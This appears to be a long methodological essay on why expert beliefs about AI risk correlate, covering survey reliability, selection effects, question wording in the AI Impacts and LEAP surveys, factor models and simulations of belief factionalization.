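LEAP asked its panelists twice about AI's impact by 2040, which gives a rough idea of whether 0.6 is realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that after nine months, 74% of those who answered both times were within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% had moved up and 11% had moved down. Panelists were spreading their probabilities over only six levels, so a change of one level is fairly large. If their answers had an SD of one level, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the first and second answers. Some panelists had genuinely changed their minds, so the reliability was probably higher than that. A quick rating on a five-point scale may well be less reliable than these forecasts.

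Noise also affects the comparison with logic. The warranted correlation of 0.08 is for beliefs measured without error, so with reliabilities of 0.6 a survey should find only about 0.05. Correcting a correlation for noise also widens its margin of error, so the safety leaders' interval of −0.01 to 0.48 becomes −0.02 to 0.80. The correction assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. But someone who fills in the whole survey on a bad day may give overly gloomy answers throughout, and shared errors of this kind raise the correlation.

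A narrow sample also shrinks correlations, an effect called range restriction. Suppose two answers each have an SD of 1 and correlate at 0.25. A straight line with a slope of 0.25 then accounts for 0.0625 of the variance in the second answer and leaves 0.9375 as scatter. In a population where the first answer is twice as spread out, the same line accounts for (0.25 × 2)² = 0.25 of variance, and the scatter stays the same. The correlation there is

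r = 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.9375) = 0.46

This may apply to the safety leaders, since half of their predicted AGI dates fall within a five-year span. But the formula assumes that the sample is narrow only because researchers selected people by their first answer, and that the slope is the same outside the sample. Neither assumption is safe for guests at a summit on existential risk.

Applying both corrections raises the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.68. Someone hoping to find that beliefs cluster tightly can therefore get that result from weak data by making two unchecked assumptions. A corrected figure is useful only alongside the raw one, and only if someone has measured the reliability and the spread.

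### When concern decides who answers

Selecting people for their overall concern can even reverse a correlation. Suppose that expecting AGI soon and expecting alignment to be hard are unrelated, and that a person's concern is the sum of the two. If only people with above-average concern answer, respondents who expect AGI late must think alignment is quite hard. Among respondents, the two beliefs then correlate at −0.47.

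The opposite happens if the most and least worried people respond and those in the middle don't. The sample then contains many people who score high on both beliefs or low on both.

| Who answers | If the true correlation is 0 | If the true correlation is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.25 |
| The more worried half | −0.47 | −0.25 |
| The most worried quarter and the least worried quarter | 0.30 | 0.51 |

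These values assume that answers follow a bell curve and that selection is simpler than it ever is in practice. Still, a summit of safety leaders probably resembles the second row, so the correlation could be stronger in the wider field than the weak one measured at the summit. Field's survey could resemble the second or the third row. About 90% of the people invited did not take part, and Field warns that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond and skeptics less likely.

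### Wording, and the dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that the median dates were 69 years apart. A member of the panel's team replied that tasks and occupations are arguably different things.

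A survey that left the milestone undefined would mix such readings. If half the respondents had one in mind and half the other, the gap between the two would by itself give their dates an SD of about 35 years. If dates for a fixed milestone have an SD of 20 years, the extra spread would halve any correlation with risk, for example from 0.25 to about 0.125. That assumes the choice of definition is unrelated to concern. If worried people favor one definition, the correlation could move in either direction.

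Answers about risk also depend on the wording. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about people failing to control AI, even though extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind.

The format of the answer may matter far more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Whichever median is right, measuring risk in percentage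 points causes a problem for correlations. On that scale, 5% is close to 1 in 15 million but 30% is far from 60%, so a few high answers can dominate *r*. A rank correlation avoids this because it uses only the order of the answers.

Random assignment prevents the version a person receives from depending on their views, but pooling the versions can still create a false correlation. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent either gave probabilities for fixed years or gave years for fixed probabilities throughout. If one format leads people to give later dates for every milestone, combining the two groups will make the dates for unrelated milestones correlate. Calculating the correlation within each group again avoids this problem.

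Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions, objected to their framing and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some have respondents assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, and he argued that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risks. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

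A survey can legitimately ask people to assume something, as any conditional forecast does, if the results make the assumption clear. But Dietterich has a point about whose views go unrecorded. Someone who is calm mainly because they doubt that such machines will ever exist can't express that doubt when the question assumes the machines will exist.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take existential risk seriously. In the FAQ, she also answers the charge that worried people were more likely to respond:

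- The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 15% of those invited took part, and 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end.
- Only 10.3% called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little gave the same median risk, 5%.
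- Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often than others but gave higher risks, so that bias points the other way.

This convincingly defends the 5% median against the charge that worried people were more likely to respond. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection to the framing, because the framing affects everyone who reads the questions. Missing answers also affect a median much less than a correlation. Suppose 5% of the field refuses to answer, and those people are two standard deviations calmer than the rest on both timelines and risk. If the two answers are unrelated among everyone else, the refusals hardly change the median, but they reduce the correlation from 0.16 to zero. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and Dietterich did so after seeing the questions.

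### The error in LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked respondents to forecast a vote, namely "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

In their report that November, Murphy and colleagues presented the answers as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. A footnote instead described these figures as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, also left out the closest match and gave only "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

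Bouchard explained the problem with an election. If a forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%. A writer who uses the name titotal then worked out how far the numbers could diverge. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks that the panel's most common choice would be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

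0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Her expected vote share is different again. If she expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and 13 when it isn't, the average weighted by her 23% probability of rapid progress is about 21 people, or 37%. (titotal's own figure is slightly lower.) So the same belief can correspond to an answer of 23%, 36% or 37%, and only 23% is her probability of rapid progress.

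Nobody knows how each panelist understood the question. The full text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it.

By December 2, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report and the announcement. In the report's new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that progress most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The team defended the question itself on the grounds that a vote in 2030 will settle it, so they can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a member of the team, added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. This seems fair, since the error involved one question out of 18, but few of the others asked about AI progress so broadly.

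Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032. People might have predicted less progress if the lowest option had been lower. A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents who expected a slower world could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some thought that scenario had already come true. These reactions suggest that panelists interpreted "slow" very differently.

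How much this error distorts the correlation between beliefs depends on how much panelists differ in their trust in the panel. If they all reasoned like titotal's first example, each answer would equal 20% plus 0.7 times the person's real probability. The correlation with P(doom) would be unaffected, but the slope of P(doom) against their answers would be about 43% too steep. In practice, panelists surely differ in their trust and in which question they thought they were answering. These differences add noise, which weakens the correlation.

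### Reading a reported correlation

These questions catch most of the errors:

1. Could someone change their mind about one belief and keep the other? If not, the survey may have measured one belief twice.
2. What was the exact question? LEAP's error was invisible in the summary of the results.
3. Does every worried answer require agreeing with a statement, or entering a large number?
4. How many pairs did the researchers test, and did they report the weak ones?
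5. Is the correlation still there within each profession, and within each version of the question?
6. Has anyone measured the reliability of the answers, or only assumed it?
7. How did people get into the sample, and could their level of concern have affected whether they took part?
8. How wide is the margin of error, and does the warranted correlation allow for the same noise and the same narrow sample?

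### A survey that would avoid these errors

The best pair of beliefs to test is how hard alignment is and how competent institutions are, because logically they should barely correlate. Survey respondents should be asked how well governments enforce technical rules in general, not whether governments will prevent an AI catastrophe.

Asking two differently worded questions about each belief and averaging the answers would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6), or 0.75. A true correlation of 0.25 would then be measured as about 0.19, and a survey of 220 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. To check the correlation within groups, such as people in machine learning, AI safety and public policy, researchers would need 220 people from each. Detecting a true correlation of 0.08 would take about 2,200 people per group, which is probably more than they could recruit.

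Researchers should draw names at random from fixed lists, pay respondents, and not mention AI risk in the invitation. When people decline the survey, researchers should offer some of them money to answer just two or three questions, to find out how their views differ from those of respondents. AI Impacts asked people who declined its 2024 survey to explain why, and only 12 of them did.

The questionnaire should define AGI once and use that definition throughout. A random half of the respondents should see each agree-or-disagree statement worded the opposite way. A few numerical questions unrelated to AI would help identify people who give high numbers to everything. For the speed of progress, titotal suggests asking people for the probability of each scenario and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. Only the prediction about the vote can be scored, but it doesn't reveal what the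 person believes about the scenarios. Before the survey starts, a few people should answer it while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts' test respondents do. This would probably have exposed the confusion over LEAP's question.

About a quarter of the respondents should answer the main questions again a month later to measure reliability directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues for asking the same panel repeatedly to tell real changes of mind from noise. Before collecting any answers, the researchers should publish the pairs they plan to test and the correlation they think logic warrants for each. Afterward, they should release every correlation, including the weak ones.

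Some of this could be done without a new survey. AI Impacts asked every respondent about extinction or a similarly bad outcome in two different ways, so the correlation between the two answers would give a rough estimate of how reliable its risk questions are.

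## Testing for a shared disposition behind the answers

If a careful survey found a strong correlation between beliefs about alignment and beliefs about institutions, the cause would probably be something about the respondents. The simplest candidate is Heninger's general factor of doom.

### The climate survey and the nine questions

The climate survey that gave Heninger the idea covered 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). He suspected that the experts worked backward from an overall sense of doom. He would prefer that people answer each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate P(doom). This is more work, so he would not be surprised if few people did it.

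Another result from the same survey doesn't fit his guess well. Experts who expected severe damage in their own country were more open to geoengineering, which is what the researchers had expected to find in general, as one of them wrote in Springer Nature Research Communities' *The future of geoengineering*. Someone answering from an overall sense of doom should be pessimistic about both their own country and geoengineering. A reader of Heninger's essay suggested that experts who think current efforts are too weak usually favor a stronger policy and see geoengineering as competing with it, which would also explain the original result. Similarly, a safety researcher who hopes for a technical solution to alignment may be pessimistic about regulation.

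For AI, Heninger listed nine questions:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How sudden will takeoff be?
3. How fragile are good values? Would a slightly different ethical system be about as good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off?
6. Will simple failures of alignment come before catastrophic ones?
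7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good rules for AI research?
9. How hard is it to enforce them?

He accepted that some pairs of answers should correlate. For example, one person might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "Aligning things is hard", and expect correlations within each category but not between them. A correlation across all nine questions would surprise him, and he would take it as a sign of a general factor. He had no good evidence for one but thought a survey of AI safety researchers might well find it.

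Heninger also suggested picking a worried or unworried answer to each of the nine questions at random, then trying to describe a plausible future that fits them all. There are 2⁹, or 512, combinations. If most of them produce a believable story, it is odd that people cluster around the all-worried and all-unworried ones. If only a few do, the clustering needs no psychological explanation. He guessed that real crises are mixed. During the Covid pandemic, he was surprised that designing a good vaccine took only two days, and that public health agencies gave in to politics so readily.

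The commenter leogao replied that a single model of AI can produce the same correlations. Several of the nine questions are different ways of asking about that model, so many of the 512 combinations of answers may be incoherent. Leogao added that a community good at finding the truth should come to agree on all but a few questions. That convergence would explain why members of one camp agree, but not why the answers correlate in a sample that includes both camps.

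Leogao expected a fast takeoff and thought corrigibility and enforcement were hard, but did not expect teaching values to be hard, thought designing good rules was relatively easy, and expected simple failures to come first. These more hopeful answers gave leogao little comfort. For instance, leogao thought the simple failures would not change enough minds. This pattern could come from a definite theory, or from settling on the conclusion first and explaining away whatever didn't fit.

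### How a one-factor model works

A one-factor model turns the hypothesis into numbers. Put every answer on a scale with an average of 0 and an SD of 1, with higher meaning more worried, and suppose that

answer = λ × F + √(1 − λ²) × e

Here *F* is a person's position on the general factor, also with an SD of 1, and *e* is everything else that affects that one answer. The loading, λ, is how strongly the factor affects the answer. Two answers have only *F* in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

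r = λ₁ × λ₂

If all nine loadings are 0.6, every pair of answers correlates at 0.36, and the factor accounts for 36% of the variance in each answer. The leading scale in a factor analysis of all nine answers would account for about 43%, because it also absorbs some of their noise.

Loadings of 0.6 allow many exceptions. Someone one SD gloomier than average has a 23% chance of giving an unworried answer to any given question, and so will give about two unworried answers out of nine on average. Leogao's three unworried answers are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. Testing the model requires a sample of people, because the model describes how answers vary together across people.

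The model can fail such a test even if every correlation is positive. For any four questions, it implies that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

because each product multiplies the same four loadings. Suppose timelines and takeoff correlate at 0.5, corrigibility and enforcement also correlate at 0.5, and all the other pairs correlate at 0.1. The first product is then 0.25 and the other two are 0.01. One factor can't produce that pattern, but two can, and they would look much like "AGI is simple" and "Aligning things is hard".

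### Why a factor need not be a mood

Even a perfect fit would not show what *F* is. It could be a mood, a theory, or a habit of reasoning, or it might not be one thing at all. For example, if there were 100 unrelated considerations about AI, and each of the nine answers were the sum of 36 of them chosen at random, any two answers would share about 13 considerations and so correlate at about 0.36. It would be hard to distinguish this from a single factor with a survey of a few hundred people, although there is only about a 1% chance that even one of the considerations would affect all nine answers.

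Answers to questions that no plausible theory connects would be more revealing. Heninger gave four examples for climate change:

- how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming
- how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace
- how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040
- how plant growth would change if particles in the upper atmosphere scattered 2% of sunlight

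He also wanted to know whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others, because a theory of AI can't explain why someone is also pessimistic about pandemics.

Researchers could also measure the suspected disposition directly and see how much of the correlation remains once they allow for it. If the disposition has the same correlation, *d*, with both answers, what remains is

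r′ = (r − d²) / (1 − d²)

If *r* is 0.36 and *d* is 0.5, the remaining correlation is about 0.15, so the disposition accounts for most of the original correlation. If *d* is 0.2, the remaining correlation is still 0.33. The measure of disposition should leave out AI, since a person's theory of AI could easily affect their optimism about technology.

### The adversarial collaboration

The most detailed evidence about what lies behind the disagreement comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI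 safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Participants forecast the risk of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments or the public were responding to AI risk better than expected.

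Such stubbornness is common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Each group here could list most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The best one for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities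 and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay near 0.2% either way.

The gap between Yael and Blake is now 22.7 percentage points. It would become about 30.3 points if testers found the abilities and 19.2 if they didn't. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is only about a point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from the more likely case, in which testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried.

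The small reduction doesn't prove that either side is closed-minded. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then be higher than 0.1%. If the two groups knew of a question that would settle most of their dispute, they would probably disagree less already.

### Gloom or a different view of pace

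If the concerned participants were simply gloomier in general, they should have given higher probabilities to all kinds of bad events and lower ones to good events. The median forecasts for 2030 don't consistently follow that pattern.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% |
| Conflict between China and Taiwan | 30% | 25% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% |
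| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Government requires testing before AI models are released | 80% | 10% |
| American economic growth averages more than 4% | 25% | 10% |

The forecasts of war between major powers suggest general pessimism, but the two groups nearly agreed about Taiwan. The row on testing fits general pessimism least well, because the concerned group was far more confident that the government would act. People who expect alarming AI also have reason to expect laws about it, and a law can pass without being adequate. But that would mean they were reasoning from a model of what AI will do, and general gloom about institutions should have lowered their forecast. On a separate question about AI regulation, the skeptics were more optimistic, at 50% against the concerned group's 36%. With 11 people in each group and about ten minutes spent on most of these forecasts,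 single rows deserve little weight.

Participants also estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the skeptical group, compared with 35% and 7.6% for the period before 2100. The long-range forecasts are harder to attribute to temperament, because cheerfulness doesn't explain why someone would give such a disaster a 30% chance.

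The larger disagreement was about pace. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to choose not to deploy some powerful systems. These beliefs could all follow from one theory about how slowly the world changes. But nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the groups' agreement on eventual harm may partly reflect how little anyone knows about the distant future.

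### Which dispositions could be responsible

Nobody seems to have given AI specialists standard tests of optimism, trust in institutions or personality and compared the scores with their views on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early readers of their report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Neither trait was measured, and superforecasters' working habits may reflect practice at tournaments. The case for each disposition therefore rests on whether it would produce the combinations of beliefs that people hold.

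The "halo effect" is the tendency for one good or bad impression of a person or brand to influence judgments of their other qualities. Someone who dislikes AI companies might conclude that their products are useless as well as harmful, which would help explain the present-harms package. The effect is a poor explanation for the near-certain-doom package, because people who hold those beliefs think AI will be extraordinarily capable.

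In "mood affiliation", a person responds to an argument according to how it affects the mood around an issue, so a gloomy person would resist any good news. The project's question about world output rising more than 15% in a single year before 2070 is a rough test of whether this explains the answers. Six of the concerned participants thought such growth would be a sign of lower risk, and five thought higher. Some participants reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was producing so much, and others that AI so productive would also be dangerous. If the concerned group had been protecting a mood, more of its members should have interpreted such growth the same way. Heninger also thought the general factor felt less emotional than mood affiliation, because people have detailed arguments for their views.

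General optimism about technology should lead people to expect both early AGI and easy alignment. If this disposition had a loading of, say, 0.6 on early AGI and −0.6 on hard alignment, the two worried answers would correlate at −0.36 in the one-factor model. Such optimism fits the accelerationists well, but it would produce a negative correlation, whereas Heninger suspected a positive one. If both dispositions exist and are equally strong, they could cancel out, so a survey that found almost no correlation would not prove that people judge each question separately.

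Trust in institutions should mainly affect answers about rules and enforcement, and through them P(doom). There is no obvious reason for it to affect answers about how sudden takeoff will be. The two groups did differ on how well they expected society to respond to danger. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the other group. Expectations about cost could also explain that gap, so it isn't a clean measure of trust. Trust in institutions could plausibly explain why some of the nine answers go together, but probably not all of them.

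The earlier tournament offers some support for a broader pessimism, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from every source they considered, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The gap was much larger for AI, so pessimism about everything can't be the whole cause. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The same pattern would appear if people held a coherent theory that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable. Such a theory would not so easily explain another finding from the study, that the most worried participants overestimated how worried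 others were about the long-range risk.

The remaining candidate is where a person places the burden of proof. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, described two styles of reasoning: "default-success", in which disaster requires a series of things to go wrong, and "default-failure", in which survival requires a series of things to go right. This difference can produce a huge disagreement about P(doom) even between people who agree about every step. Suppose there are five independent steps and two people give each an even chance of going well. The person who thinks disaster requires all five to go wrong would put its probability at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The person who thinks survival requires all five to go right would put the probability of disaster at about 97%.

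This alone wouldn't make answers to the separate questions correlate, but people also need a default for each question. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly until proven otherwise will expect late AGI, a gradual takeoff and plenty of time for governments to respond. The skeptics tended to start from that assumption. The concerned group tended to start from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Different starting points fit the collaboration's results better than gloom does, because they explain why the groups disagreed much more about this century than about the next thousand years. This difference may also be the hardest to talk through. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a commenter noticed that the skeptics' list of the other side's best arguments left out the claim that survival requires many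 things to go right.

Commenters there also disagreed about whether the concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments is a disposition at all. One thought the position required it, since skeptics can point out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that kills everyone, while anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory. Another replied that this doesn't make the theory any likelier to be true, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. A third asked whether the concerned participants reason this way about everything or only about AI. If they do it only about AI, it may be special pleading, but if they do it in every debate, it would be a real difference in method, which researchers could check against each person's forecasting record.

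## Testing for community sorting and social influence

Beliefs can also cluster because of the communities people belong to. A community can end up full of people with the same set of beliefs because people who already hold them join, because members persuade one another, or because dissenters leave or stop speaking up. A single survey can't separate these processes because it records what members think now, not what they thought when they joined. To separate them, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

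### Joining, persuading and leaving

Suppose a group of 100 people has an average P(doom) of 20%. Two years later it still has 100 members, but their average is 30%. Twenty people with an average of 12% have left, which by itself raises the average of the remaining 80 to 22%. The average among those 80 has since risen to 25%, and twenty newcomers with an average of 50% bring the whole group to 30%. Leaving accounts for two points of the ten-point rise, changes of mind for three, and joining for five.

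Even the three-point rise may not be due to persuasion, because members follow the same news as everyone else. If similar people outside the group rose by two points in those years, the group's influence could explain only one point.

| Process | Same person over time | Newcomers | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Little change | Already hold the package | Much like those who stay |
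| Persuasion | Moves toward the group, perhaps mostly in the first months | Hold mixed views | Much like those who stay |
| Leaving | Little change | Hold mixed views | Disagree more than those who stay |
| Silence | Public answers move, anonymous ones don't | Hold mixed views | Few leave, but dissenters skip surveys |
| New evidence | Moves, and so do outsiders | Move before they join | Move too |

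Joining and leaving move people between communities without changing what anyone believes, so they can alter the correlation between two beliefs in samples from particular communities but not in the whole population. A package of beliefs can form across the field only if some people change their beliefs.

Joining and persuasion together can easily make two beliefs correlate. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI early, and half of those join a safety community that nobody else joins. Nobody joins because of their opinion of governments. But members often discuss how well governments enforce technical rules, and 80% come to think they do it badly, compared with 50% of people outside the community. Among all the researchers who expect AGI early, 65% then hold this view, compared with 50% of the rest, and the two beliefs correlate at about 0.15.

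Political scientists use "sorting" slightly differently, to mean that people's opinions come to line up with their party and with each other. They distinguish it from polarization, in which opinions grow more extreme. Voters could split evenly on two issues for decades while Converse's constraint between the issues rose from zero to one. Similarly, a community's average P(doom) might stay constant while its beliefs became more strongly correlated, so researchers need to track correlations as well as averages.

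*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that this kind of sorting makes changes of opinion predictable, which they shouldn't be for someone who responds only to evidence. If a student starting a safety fellowship expects to think worse of governments in a year, she should either think worse of them already or suspect that something besides evidence will change her mind. An outsider's prediction is a weaker sign of such influence, because the outsider may know facts she hasn't learned yet.

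### How mistrust can create factions

In *Endogenous epistemic factionalization* (2021), the philosophers James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor showed that beliefs about unrelated questions can come to correlate even if everyone honestly wants the truth. Their simulated people go through these steps:

1. Each question is a choice between two methods, A and B. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but people can't tell at the start whether its rate is 55% or 45%.
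2. Each person starts with a random probability that B is better, chosen separately for each question.
3. On each question, people try the method they currently favor and tell everyone the results. Only those who favor B produce evidence about B.
4. People update on the results, but they give less weight to evidence from someone whose beliefs differ from theirs across all the questions. Then they start again from step 3.

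The discounting in step 4 amounts to

new belief = t × b + (1 − t) × old belief, where t = 1 − m × d

Here *b* is the belief a fully trusting person would reach, *d* is the distance between the two people's beliefs, and *m* is how steeply trust falls with distance. If *t* would be negative, it counts as zero and the listener ignores the evidence.

For example, suppose Clara and David have a colleague who is certain, correctly, that B is better on two questions. Clara gives B a 90% chance on the first question and 40% on the second. David gives it 40% on both. Clara's distance from the colleague is √(0.1² + 0.6²), or 0.61, and David's is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. With *m* at 1.25, Clara's trust is 0.24 and David's is zero. The colleague then reports that B worked 28 times out of 50 on the second question. That would move a fully trusting person from 40% to 69%, but it moves Clara to 47% and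 leaves David at 40%. Another report like it takes Clara past 50%, so she starts testing B herself.

Clara is wrong about one question, and her beliefs are still close enough to those of people who are right about both that she listens to them. David is wrong about both questions and will stay wrong unless someone whose beliefs are closer to his produces evidence. As people like Clara change their minds, the population tends to divide into people who are right about most questions and people who are wrong about most, although mixed factions can survive.

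The correlation depends on people judging a source by its views on all the questions. If they discounted evidence only for disagreement on the question at hand, they might still split on each question, but the splits would be unrelated. Mistrust also has to be strong. With two questions, two people's beliefs can be at most √2 apart, so if *m* is below about 0.7, everyone gives everyone some weight and people gradually come to accept the evidence.

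In the simulation, only believers in B test it. In the discussion under *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a reader re-ran the simulation with people who estimate how well B works, instead of just whether it beats A. Their estimates ended up at or below the true rate, because people who overrate B keep testing it and correct their estimates, while people who underrate it stop. By analogy, someone who wrongly dismisses a danger from AI might be harder to correct than someone who wrongly fears it, because people rarely test for dangers they don't believe in. But a worried researcher who finds no sign of deception can conclude that the AI is hiding it, so further testing may not correct the fear.

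*Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* explains why mistrust is a useful addition to the more familiar explanations. An ideology can't link topics it doesn't address, and loyalty to a tribe can't explain disagreement on narrow technical points that nobody treats as a sign of membership. Several of Heninger's nine questions, such as how hard it is to make an AGI corrigible, are fairly technical. Mistrust could link answers to these questions with opinions about regulation, even without tribal loyalty.

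Weatherall and O'Connor's model leaves out several features that matter for AI. Nobody joins or leaves the community, the questions have no logical links, and people never adjust their trust when a source turns out to be right. There are also no public events, such as the release of an AI system that people can try themselves, whatever they think of those who predicted it. Some discounting of other people's evidence is sensible, since a person who has got several other questions wrong is probably a worse guide to the next one.

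Factions can form without any mistrust between people. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) models people who see the same evidence, agree on how their beliefs bear on one another, and differ only in their starting opinions. For example, two researchers might each give a new AI system a 50% chance of being safe, while one is 90% sure that its developer is honest and the other only 10% sure. They agree that an honest developer would announce a clean safety test 90% of the time if the system is safe and 10% if it isn't. They also agree that a dishonest developer would do so 60% of the time if the system is safe and 90% if it isn't, because it then has more to hide. When the developer announces a clean test, the trusting researcher's probability that the system is safe rises to 83%, and the distrustful researcher's falls to 43%. Across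 many such people, trust in developers and belief in safety would become correlated, although everyone reasoned correctly from the same announcement.

Freeborn also shows that if such people's beliefs spread apart overall, they must do so in factions rather than in all directions at once. This happens when the evidence is too incomplete to settle every question, which is certainly true of AI risk. So a correlation that grows over time is not in itself a sign of groupthink. Factions form in Freeborn's model only if the questions are linked, and in Weatherall and O'Connor's only if people listen selectively to one another. A growing correlation between beliefs about alignment difficulty and beliefs about government competence, found mainly among people in close contact, would favor Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

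### The dispute over the summit survey

Critics of the survey of 59 safety leaders suspected that both sorting and persuasion had shaped its results. One called the process an echo chamber in which the organizers invite people partly because they share a cluster of ideas, tell them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, poll them, and then present the results as what leaders in the field agree on. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The complaint was partly about the finding that 43 of the leaders wanted more resources for preventing a small group from seizing power with AI. Widely read memos on the reading list had argued for this.

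The organizer accepted that the guests were selected for their views since the event was about existential risk. He also accepted that some talks and popular memos had stressed the seizure of power, and that some people took the survey after reading those memos. But the organizers picked out memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Some of the organizers' picks then did worse, while memos on the risks from aligned AI did very well. He had wanted a survey partly because he had already heard disagreements about resources. He thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data.

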